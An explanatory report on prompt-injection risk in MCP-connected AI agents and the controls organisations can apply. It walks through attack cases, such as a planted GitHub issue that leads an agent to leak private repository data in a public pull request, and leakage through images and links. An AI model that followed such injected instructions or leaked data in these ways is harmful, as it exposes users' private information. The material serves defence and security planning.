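The researchers also built ten chains of three tools, nine of them by randomly combining tools from different servers. They tried each chain ten times with approval prompts switched off. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts leaked data. A chain that read a web page, then read a Slack channel's history, and then created an email campaign leaked data in four of its ten attempts. A chain that read and sent mail within one Microsoft 365 MCP server leaked data in three.

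The one chain that never leaked was made up of web pages, work plans and a tool for naming folders in a music collection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model is less likely to follow instructions that join unrelated tools. The labels would still flag this chain, so they are a cautious measure of risk.

The results depended heavily on the model. On a chain that read a web page, opened a local file and sent the file's contents through Gmail, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked in most of theirs. But those attempts used only three prompts, and the contestants in LLMail-Inject did far better once they could revise their emails.

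### The GitHub case and toxic-flow analysis

A single server can also provide the whole trifecta. GitHub stores programmers' code in repositories, which may be public or private, and its official MCP server can work with both. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how a stranger could use the public ones to reach the private ones:

| Step | Property |
|---|---|
| The agent reads an issue that a stranger filed in a public repository | Untrusted content |
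| It follows the instructions in the issue and reads the user's private repositories | Private data |
| It opens a pull request, a proposed code change, in the public repository | External communication |

Invariant Labs ran the attack on demonstration repositories, using Claude 4 Opus in Claude Desktop. The user only asked the agent to look at the open issues. The resulting public pull request disclosed the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks for approval of each call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow". It doesn't report how often the attack failed.

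The server's code had no flaw for GitHub to patch. Invariant Labs instead proposed a rule that an agent may access only one repository per session, which keeps private code out of any session that contains strangers' issues. In an office, a similar rule might limit a session to one customer's tickets. The repository rule hinders work that needs two repositories, and since it covers only GitHub's tools, it wouldn't stop the agent from emailing private code to someone.

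Two months later Invariant Labs, by then part of the security company Snyk, published a more general method called toxic-flow analysis. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* defines a toxic flow as a sequence of actions that leads from an attacker's instructions to sensitive data and then to a way of sending that data out. Every step may be a normal use of a tool.

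Snyk's *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes the analysis in two stages. Software first draws a graph of the sequences in which the agent could call its tools, and marks how far each tool can be trusted, how sensitive its data is and whether it could send data out. It then identifies and scores the sequences that would cause a leak. In the GitHub case, it would flag the path from the public issue to the private repository to the public pull request.

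Checking the order in which an agent uses its connectors can avoid some false alarms. For example, if a host disables every outbound route as soon as the agent reads a stranger's text, a check of the combined labels still flags the session, although no path to a leak remains. But there are many more possible sequences than sets of connectors. Five connectors can form 325 sequences even if the agent uses each one at most once, so software should do the checking.

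Snyk's definition is also too narrow about the order of events. If the agent summarises a confidential contract and then opens a stranger's email, the contract is already in its context when the injection arrives. The outbound action has to come last, but the other two steps can happen in either order, so a company testing such software should try both orders.

There is little public evidence of how well the method works. Invariant Labs released it as a preview in its own scanner, and the announcement contains neither the scoring formula nor a count of leaks found and missed. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026) calls it a primary technique for finding unsafe data paths, but the consultancy lists it under "Assess", its category for techniques worth exploring. The labels are a sensible place to start and supply much of the information the graph needs.

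### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta, the owner of Facebook and a developer of AI models, turned a similar idea into a design rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent may have at most two of these within a session. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must approve what the agent does. Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections.

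Meta's rule differs from the trifecta mainly by including "change state". An agent that can read a mailbox and delete messages but cannot send data out doesn't meet the trifecta, which requires external communication. A stranger's email could still make it delete a competitor's offer. Under Meta's rule, this agent has all three properties. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the change because the trifecta covers only data theft.

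An obvious objection is that a useful email assistant needs all three properties. Meta uses this very example, which it calls Email-Bot, and suggests three ways to remove a property. Each has a cost:

| Property removed | Meta's suggestion | Cost for an office |
|---|---|---|
| A | Process only mail from trusted senders | New customers get no help, and a colleague may forward a stranger's text |
| B | Give the agent no sensitive data, as in a test environment | It can't work with the real mailbox |
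| C | Send only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Someone has to read the drafts |

Removing C restricts the agent least, because it can still read, sort and draft by itself. However, human approval has to cover every outbound route. OpenAI warns that if the agent has already read sensitive records, approving an outgoing message doesn't undo that or stop the records from leaving by another permitted path, such as a web search. Meta also accepts that a person may confirm a warning without reading it, and that some desirable uses, such as an agent running in the background, don't fit the rule well.

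A session's properties can sometimes change partway through. In Meta's example, an agent first does research on the internet without access to private data. It then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This works if the switch also disables images, links and changes to records. Passing a summary of the web pages to a new session offers limited protection, because an injected instruction may survive in the summary.

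Willison raised a different objection, that Meta's original diagram wrongly marked every pair of properties as "safe". He argued that untrusted input combined with the ability to change things can do harm even without private data, and that making an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, not just private data, so an agent without B may change things only where the changes don't matter, for example in an isolated sandbox. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk" in the diagram. This answers the objection only if a company interprets "sensitive" broadly. An agent that answers public tickets without access to confidential data could still promise a customer a refund in the company's name. If the company regards its help desk as sensitive, that agent has all three properties and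 needs approval.

Other pairs carry risks too. With A and B, an attacker can still plant a false answer, and with B and C, the agent can still post in the wrong channel by mistake. Meta says that the rule doesn't protect against agents' own mistakes or less serious effects of injection, and that companies should still restrict permissions.

Despite the objection, Willison considers the rule the best practical advice available, partly because of *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). In that study, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, adapting their attacks to each one. Most defences failed more than 90% of the time. Models have improved since then, but removing a property limits the damage even when a model follows an injected instruction.

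### Pynt's 92% figure

The most quoted number on combined servers comes from Pynt, a company that sells security for APIs. VentureBeat reported its finding as a 92% "probability of exploitation" for a company that uses ten MCP servers. If each server had an independent 9% chance of exploitation, the figure Pynt gives for one server, the chance for ten would be

1 − 0.91^10 ≈ 0.61, or about 61%.

Pynt (2025) examined 281 MCP setups from public documentation and open-source frameworks. It found that 72% exposed a sensitive capability, such as running code or changing files, and 13% accepted input from untrusted sources. It rated the 9% with both traits as high-risk. Pynt did not count how many setups attackers had exploited, so these percentages are not rates of attack.

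Pynt describes the 9%, 52% and 92% figures in different ways. Yosef's *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs* labels them "high-risk", while Pynt's press release and blog call them exploitation risk. The blog also describes a few cases in which a crafted email or Slack message led an agent to run code. These cases show that such combinations can be dangerous, but not how often attackers use them.

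DeepLearning.AI's *MCP Poses Security Risks* describes the figures for several servers as estimates and notes that Yosef didn't disclose the formula. A simple model reproduces them. Suppose that 72% of servers have only a sensitive capability, 13% only untrusted input, 9% both and the remaining 6% neither. If a company picks *n* servers at random, the chance that the group includes both traits is

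1 − 0.78^*n* − 0.19^*n* + 0.06^*n*.

Here 0.78^*n* is the chance that no server accepts untrusted input, and 0.19^*n* is the chance that none has a sensitive capability. The last term corrects for counting groups with neither trait twice. The results match Pynt's numbers at every point:

| Servers | Independent 9% risks | Model with separate groups | Pynt's figure | Model with the 9% inside the other two groups |
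|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 17% | 36% | 36% | 22% |
| 3 | 25% | 52% | 52% | 33% |
| 5 | 38% | 71% | 71% | 50% |
| 10 | 61% | 92% | 92% | 75% |

The 92% is thus almost certainly the output of a model. Pynt's figures are justifiably higher than those for independent risks, because a server with one trait and a server with the other are risky together even if neither is risky alone.

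But the model seems to count some setups twice. Pynt writes that 9% of setups "combined both above traits", which suggests that they are already part of the 72% and the 13%, yet the model treats them as a separate group. Correcting for this overlap, as in the last column, gives about 75% for ten servers.

Even the corrected figure applies only to servers picked at random, and companies choose theirs for a purpose. A single mail connector that can read and send already has both of Pynt's traits, while ten servers that only read documents written by staff may have no untrusted input. A company that knows which tools it will use does not need to estimate a probability, because it can check the labels for the risky combination.

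## Limits that organisations place on the tools they enable

Labels show which tools a company should restrict or keep apart, but they don't enforce those restrictions. The company can enforce them in the host's settings, in the MCP server or on its network, or it can have an employee check what the agent is about to do.

### What administrators can set as of late 2026

Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot all let administrators switch connectors on and off. The products differ more in how they handle individual tools and tools that a vendor adds later.

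| | Claude | ChatGPT | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors at the start | Off until an owner adds them, on Team and Enterprise plans | On in Business; a selected set on in new Enterprise workspaces | Microsoft-published MCP connectors come on after a seven-day review period |
| Individual tools | Always allow, needs approval or blocked | Read and write actions on or off, if the app supports it | These connectors are read-only, and administrators control each one as a whole |
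| Approval | Set for each tool | Set for the workspace or an app | Copilot Cowork asks before sensitive actions |
| Newly added tools | The connector and role guides give no rule | Enable all, enable only read actions, or disable | Software screens them, with no separate switch for administrators |

In Claude, the organisation-wide setting for a tool applies to everyone, and employees can't loosen it. Anthropic gives the example of letting Claude search and summarise email but not send it.

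Enterprise customers can also set permissions by role, and Claude applies the stricter of the role's permission and the organisation's. But if an employee has several roles, the most permissive one applies. Suppose the general staff role blocks sending mail, the sales role allows it, and the organisation-wide setting is "Always allow". An employee with both roles can have Claude send mail, and can choose to let it do so without approving each message. An administrator who wants to block a tool for everyone has to block it in the organisation-wide setting.

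Roles also control web search, memory and code execution, so a company can withhold web search from staff who use Claude with the internal wiki. An employee who needs both has to choose to use them in separate conversations, because a role's permissions apply to all of the employee's conversations and can't enforce the separation.

OpenAI calls ChatGPT's connectors apps. Its *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes separate controls for what an app can do and when ChatGPT needs approval. The strictest level requires approval before every read and every change, the next requires it only before changes, and a third lets ChatGPT approve actions it classifies as low-risk. Some apps have no settings for individual actions, so an administrator can only allow or block the whole app.

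These approval levels cover ordinary conversations. For workspace agents, which staff build for repeated tasks, the builder decides which actions need approval. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, these agents generally use a shared connection when they run in Slack, because Slack can't pause for each user to sign in. Anyone who can give an agent a task there may benefit from access they don't have themselves, as with a broad service account.

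ChatGPT Enterprise can also exclude Outlook messages that have selected sensitivity labels. Administrators must add each sublabel separately, and the setting does not check labels inside attachments. A confidential spreadsheet attached to an unlabelled email could therefore still reach the model. OpenAI advises testing one permitted and one restricted item after each change.

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a built-in assistant, but its federated connectors use MCP to read live data from services such as Notion, HubSpot and Google Calendar. Microsoft's *Federated connectors overview* says that only administrators can see a new connector for the first seven days. Unless they disable it by then, it becomes available to users, although administrators can limit it to chosen groups. A company that doesn't check for new connectors every week can end up with one that nobody has reviewed.

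Microsoft has also moved the control that blocks all these connectors at once. Companies that used the old command had to switch to a setting called "Allowed agent types". The new setting took effect on 5 October 2026, according to itelio's *Manage Copilot connectors (Global setting) from Agent 365*, a repost of a Microsoft notice, while Collab365's *Microsoft moves Copilot connector controls before October deadline* gives the deadline as 20 October. Both dates have passed, so a company that once blocked every connector should check that the block still works.

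In June 2026, Microsoft began letting some Copilot agents fetch their list of tools from the MCP server each time they run, so a new or changed tool can reach users without anyone republishing the agent. Microsoft screens each change with classifiers for harmful content and injected instructions, but an administrator who objects to changing tools can only block the agent or limit who uses it. itelio's *Introducing dynamic tool discovery for MCP-based agents and connectors* reposts Microsoft's plan to extend dynamic tool discovery to federated connectors in July.

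This fits poorly with Microsoft's own advice, published the same month, to review changes to tool descriptions as carefully as changes to a system prompt. Classifiers can catch crude attacks, but the four detectors that Jia and colleagues tested, which did not include Microsoft's classifiers, missed nearly all of ContextLeak's tool descriptions.

Companies that build their own agents on Microsoft's Power Platform have a stricter option, advanced connector policies, which Microsoft made generally available in June. These policies cover individual actions and MCP servers. According to a notice reposted by itelio, they block every certified connector and action, including new ones, until an administrator allows it. Custom connectors need a separate policy.

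None of these settings controls every agent on an employee's computer. Anthropic notes that its connector permissions don't govern connectors that staff run locally. Employees might also connect a work mailbox to a personal AI account. Anthropic's *Restrict verified-domain connectors to your enterprise* explains how to prevent this for supported services. OpenAI offers a similar restriction on request, but enabling it doesn't disconnect accounts that employees have already linked.

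### Limits on where data can go

The easiest way to limit outbound email is usually to let the agent draft messages but not send them. An employee checks each draft and sends it from the mail program, so the company's usual checks on outgoing mail apply. This works well for correspondence but not for a support bot that has to answer tickets overnight.

If the agent must send messages, the company can restrict it to approved recipients or domains. The mail service or MCP server has to enforce this list, because the model may not follow an instruction in its prompt. A list of domains is easier to maintain than a list of people, but it allows far more recipients. If a company approves a free email provider because some customers use it, an attacker can open an account there. Neither kind of list protects against an attacker who has taken over an approved supplier's mailbox.

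A list of approved recipients doesn't stop data leaking through images, link previews or search terms. A company also has to disable link previews in its chat service and choose a host that doesn't load outside images. The NSA recommends sending traffic from a company's own MCP servers through a filtering proxy, a program that allows only specified addresses and types of request. It also suggests data loss prevention (DLP) software for these connections.

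If a company runs its own MCP server for Jira, a proxy could let that server contact only the company's Jira address. Malicious code in the server could then not send data elsewhere, but it could still put data into Jira, for example in a comment that a customer can read.

The proxy helps only if the traffic passes through it. According to Anthropic, Claude reaches custom remote connectors from Anthropic's cloud, even when the employee uses the desktop application, so those calls would not pass through a proxy in the company's office. For remote connectors, the company could instead run an MCP gateway, a server that receives the host's calls, checks them and passes them on. The gateway can block a tool, limit its arguments or record the call before the request reaches the mail service.

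Gateways also add risk because they read everything that passes through them and often hold credentials for several systems, so a break-in could expose all of those systems. The NSA describes security proxies that understand MCP as limited and still maturing, and advises caution with sensitive data. A simple gateway that blocks unknown tools and recipients is easier to test than one designed to recognise malicious text.

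### A worked example: the Proton Bridge MCP server

In August 2026 Considus, which develops an MCP server for Proton Mail, published an account of the server's defences and their limits, *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops*. Considus assumes that a stranger's instructions will reach the model, so the server is designed to limit what the model can do if it follows them.

The server has three modes. In `readonly` mode, the agent gets no tool that can change mail or files. In `organise` mode, it can also file, label and draft messages, but it does not get the five tools that send mail. In `full` mode, it gets every tool. The developer prefers removing a tool to refusing its use, because a refusal appears in the conversation, where injected text may counter it.

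In `full` mode, the server also checks where it first found a recipient's address. It accepts addresses from the From, To, Cc and Reply-To fields of a message and refuses those found only in the body or an attachment. If a stranger's email tells the agent to forward invoices to an address mentioned only in the text, the server refuses even if the agent tries to comply. The employee can approve such an address in a configuration file that the agent can't edit.

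| Defence | What it prevents | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Label marking attachment text as untrusted | Some mistakes by a model that heeds the label | The model can ignore it |
| No sending tools in `organise` mode | Sending mail through this server | Another server may offer a sending tool |
| Recipient rule | Mail to an address hidden in a message or attachment | The attacker's address may be in a header |
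| List of permitted senders | Mail in someone else's name | The agent can still write in the employee's name |
| Confirmation flag | Sending by a cooperative model that hasn't asked | The model sets the flag itself |

Under the recipient rule as Considus describes it, anyone who emails the employee counts as a legitimate correspondent, because they appear in the From field. A stranger could therefore ask the agent to reply with last month's invoices, or put a different address in the Reply-To field. A stricter rule would accept only people the employee has already written to, but then the employee would have to approve every first reply to a new customer.

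The confirmation flag is weaker. A sending tool won't run unless the model includes `confirmed=true`, which the model should do only after showing the employee the recipient, subject and text. The developer calls this "a speed bump and not a wall", because a model that follows injected instructions can set the flag without asking anyone. Another Proton Mail server, listed on Glama, has an option to ask the user through the host application instead. This is stronger if the host shows the question to a person and doesn't let the model answer it.

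The design can't control what the host does with mail after the server returns it. Even in `readonly` mode, a message's contents could leak through a web search or an image in the agent's answer.

### What human approval can catch

An employee reviewing an email can notice mistakes that software misses, because they know whether they asked for it, whether this Dana is the right one, and whether the customer should see the discount. Approval also works against unfamiliar attacks, since the employee can question why the agent is trying to email a stranger without recognising an injection.

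To make that judgement, the employee has to see:

- every recipient, including copied addresses, with the full address and not just a display name
- the complete message, with long lines wrapped and hidden text visible
- every attachment, and the full address behind each link
- for a channel, ticket or shared file, who outside the company can read it

It would also help to see a note of where each passage came from, such as an internal wiki page.

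Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, a built-in agent for longer tasks, shows a preview of an email before the user approves it and marks medium- and high-risk actions with a risk level, according to Microsoft. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* also describes a "Don't ask again" option, which skips the approval prompt for similar actions in the same conversation. An employee could choose it after a harmless first email, and the agent might then read a hostile message and send a second email without asking for approval.

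According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, members of a company workspace don't get a lasting "Always allow" option when ChatGPT asks them to approve an app's action, though they may be able to allow future low-risk actions. OpenAI gives sending an email as an example of an action that may need more review.

Anthropic's descriptions of Claude Cowork, its product for longer tasks, differ on how often employees must approve changes by default. Its guide to roles says they approve write tools for each task, but its course for administrators says they approve each write. A company should test which applies, because one task may include several emails that a single approval could cover.

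The main argument against relying on approval is that people get used to clicking. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its programming tool approved 93% of permission requests. This shows that users get little practice in refusing, though it doesn't prove they are careless, since most requests are probably harmless. If one request in 1,000 were malicious, someone who approved everything would be right 999 times and might never learn of the mistake.

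*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33% of Firefox's. They clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing in either browser. Whether people heed a warning therefore seems to depend a good deal on its design and subject. These rates may not apply to agents' requests for approval, because a browser warning interrupts people who want to visit a page, while an agent's request usually concerns work they have just asked for.

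A company can control how often an agent asks an employee for approval. If the agent asks before each of eight mail searches and then before sending one email, the first eight prompts give the employee almost nothing to judge, and they may have stopped reading by the ninth. Allowing the searches without approval and asking only about the email would probably get a more careful answer, provided the session has no other way to send data out.

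Approval also fails when the approval window doesn't show what will happen, as with postmark-mcp's hidden recipient, or when no window appears, as when data leaks through an image address. The NSA adds that a server the user already trusts can often gain new capabilities without further approval.

Approval is a useful last check on a small number of visible, outbound actions. It is a poor substitute for removing a tool nobody needs, and it shouldn't be the only control on an agent that handles hundreds of messages a day.

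### Designs that separate instructions from data

Some researchers have tried to build agents in which a stranger's text can't choose the next action. The best-known example is CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). CaMeL uses two models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out the agent's plan and checks each step.

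Suppose an employee asks the agent to find the due date in a supplier's latest email and send it to Dana in finance. The first model sees only this request and the available tools. It writes a short program, which in simplified form might be:

```python
mail = search_mail(sender="supplier.example", newest=True)
due = extract(mail, question="When is payment due?", answer_type="date")
send_mail(to="dana@company.example", body=due)
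```

The interpreter runs the first line and stores the supplier's email without showing it to the model that wrote the program. For the second line, it passes the email to another model, which has no tools and can only return a date. Before running the third line, the interpreter checks a policy. It has traced Dana's address to the employee and the date to the supplier, so it can allow the message.

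If the supplier's email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the second model may accept it as genuine but has no tool to carry it out. The first model never reads the email. The worst outcome in this example is that Dana receives a false date.

The policy matters more if the employee asks the agent to send a contract to "the address in the supplier's email", because the recipient then comes from untrusted text. The interpreter has recorded where the address came from, so it can refuse or ask the employee. The Proton Bridge recipient rule applies the same idea to one kind of data.

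CaMeL also tracks who may read each piece of data. If a summary combines two documents, only people allowed to read both may receive it:

readers of the summary = readers of document A ∩ readers of document B

If Ana and Dana can read the first document, and Dana and Lee can read the second, the agent may send a summary of both only to Dana. This is more precise than labelling a whole session, because the agent can still send Ana something that comes only from the first document.

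On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. AgentDojo's attacks are fairly easy to detect, but this matters less for CaMeL than for a filter, because CaMeL's restrictions don't depend on recognising an attack's wording. The guarantees cover only what the policies forbid, so if a policy lets the agent send confidential files to any colleague, CaMeL won't stop it from sending them to the wrong one.

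*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches two labels to data. One records whether the source is trustworthy, and the other records who may see the data. When the agent combines data, the result gets the more restrictive label of each kind. FIDES can store an untrusted tool result in a variable so that the main model can continue planning without reading it. If the model does read the result, the labels on its context change, and FIDES may then forbid some later actions.

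Both designs work well for tasks in which the employee can state the action in advance. They work much less well for a request such as "deal with whatever people have asked for in my inbox", because the emails have to determine the actions. Someone also has to write the policies, and if these require the employee to answer too many questions, habitual approval becomes a problem again.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster and colleagues, 2026) applies CaMeL's approach to agents that operate a screen. The model plans all the possible branches before it sees any untrusted content. The design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a test of computer tasks, a much larger loss than CaMeL's on AgentDojo. An attacker could still change what appears on the screen to make the agent take the wrong permitted branch.

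The administrators' guides for Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot don't describe a setting that turns on a design like CaMeL. A company that wants such a design would probably have to build its own agent, which is easier to justify for a narrow task such as reading invoices than for a general assistant.

### Logs, inventories and the gaps between defences

Preventive limits can fail without anyone noticing, so a company also needs records of tool calls. The NSA suggests logging the arguments and identities involved in each call and, where feasible, hashes of the results. Investigators could then confirm that a saved email is the one the tool returned, without the log containing another copy of it. The NSA also recommends sending these records to the company's existing security monitoring, which could flag an agent that suddenly reads hundreds of messages.

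The records available depend on the product and plan. Only eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces can use ChatGPT's compliance platform, and OpenAI advises customers to confirm what the platform records for each app. Microsoft records interactions with Copilot agents in its Purview audit log, which administrators can search by agent name. Neither the platform nor the audit log replaces the mail or chat service's own logs.

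An inventory based on approved connectors will miss servers that staff installed themselves. The NSA therefore recommends regularly scanning the company's network for MCP servers that require no login, have known flaws or have unrestricted internet access. A network scan may not find a local server that communicates only with a program on the same computer, so the company also needs to check individual computers. For agents in general, the NSA refers readers to the multinational guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from April 2026.

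The NSA also advises treating every tool's output as untrusted input to the next tool, even if the company has vetted both. A company could, for example, limit how much text passes from a mail search to a chat post. This would stop an agent from posting a whole mailbox, but not from posting a password, which would fit within almost any limit.

*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) examines where such defences belong in an MCP system, which it divides into six layers: the model, the host, the client software, the server and its tools, the network, and the registries and suppliers that distribute servers. For each attack, the paper identifies the earliest layer that could prevent the attack and a second that could contain it if the first failed.

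They then compared existing academic and commercial defences with this map and found that most concentrate on tools, with persistent gaps in the host, the network and the supply chain. These gaps match the incidents fairly well. EchoLeak succeeded partly because of how the host displayed links and images, and postmark-mcp reached its users through a public package registry.

The map shows whether anyone has proposed a defence in a layer, not whether that defence works. Rostamzadeh and colleagues assigned the layers by who has the authority and information to act and did not weight them by how often attacks occur. The study is therefore better for finding neglected areas than for allocating a budget. A company that has bought a scanner for tool descriptions could use the study to ask who checks the host's image loading, the server's outgoing connections and the source of each package.

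### Matching limits to risk tiers

Each tool's risk tier determines its level of control. Low-risk tools are open, medium-risk tools are restricted, and high-risk tools either need approval for each call or stay off.

| Risk | Examples | Setting in the host | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Creating a draft that the agent can't send | Always allow | Basic logging |
| Middle | Searching mail, posting in an internal channel | Allow for certain staff, and disable new tools until someone reviews them | No web search or outside images in the session; link previews off; access only to the mailboxes and channels needed |
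| High | Sending external mail, answering a customer's ticket | Needs approval for each call | Approved recipients, DLP checks on outgoing mail, full logs and alerts |
| High, with lasting effects | Deleting mail permanently, creating forwarding rules | Blocked | A named manager must approve any exception |

A tool's level can rise because of what else the session includes. If an employee needs to search both mail and the web in one conversation, the company can require approval for the web searches or have a separate agent without mail access run them.

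Not every product supports all of these settings. If the host can only switch a whole connector on or off, the company has to judge the connector's risk by its most dangerous tool. The company may be able to avoid this by requesting a narrower OAuth scope or putting a gateway in front of the server.

Anthropic's course for administrators recommends starting with read-only access for the groups that need a system, and adding write access once a group's work shows that it needs it and the person responsible for the data risk has agreed. This order is more secure, and it is also more practical because adding a tool is less disruptive than removing one. Removal breaks the routines people have built around the tool, and an administrator who expects complaints may put off a restriction that the company needs.
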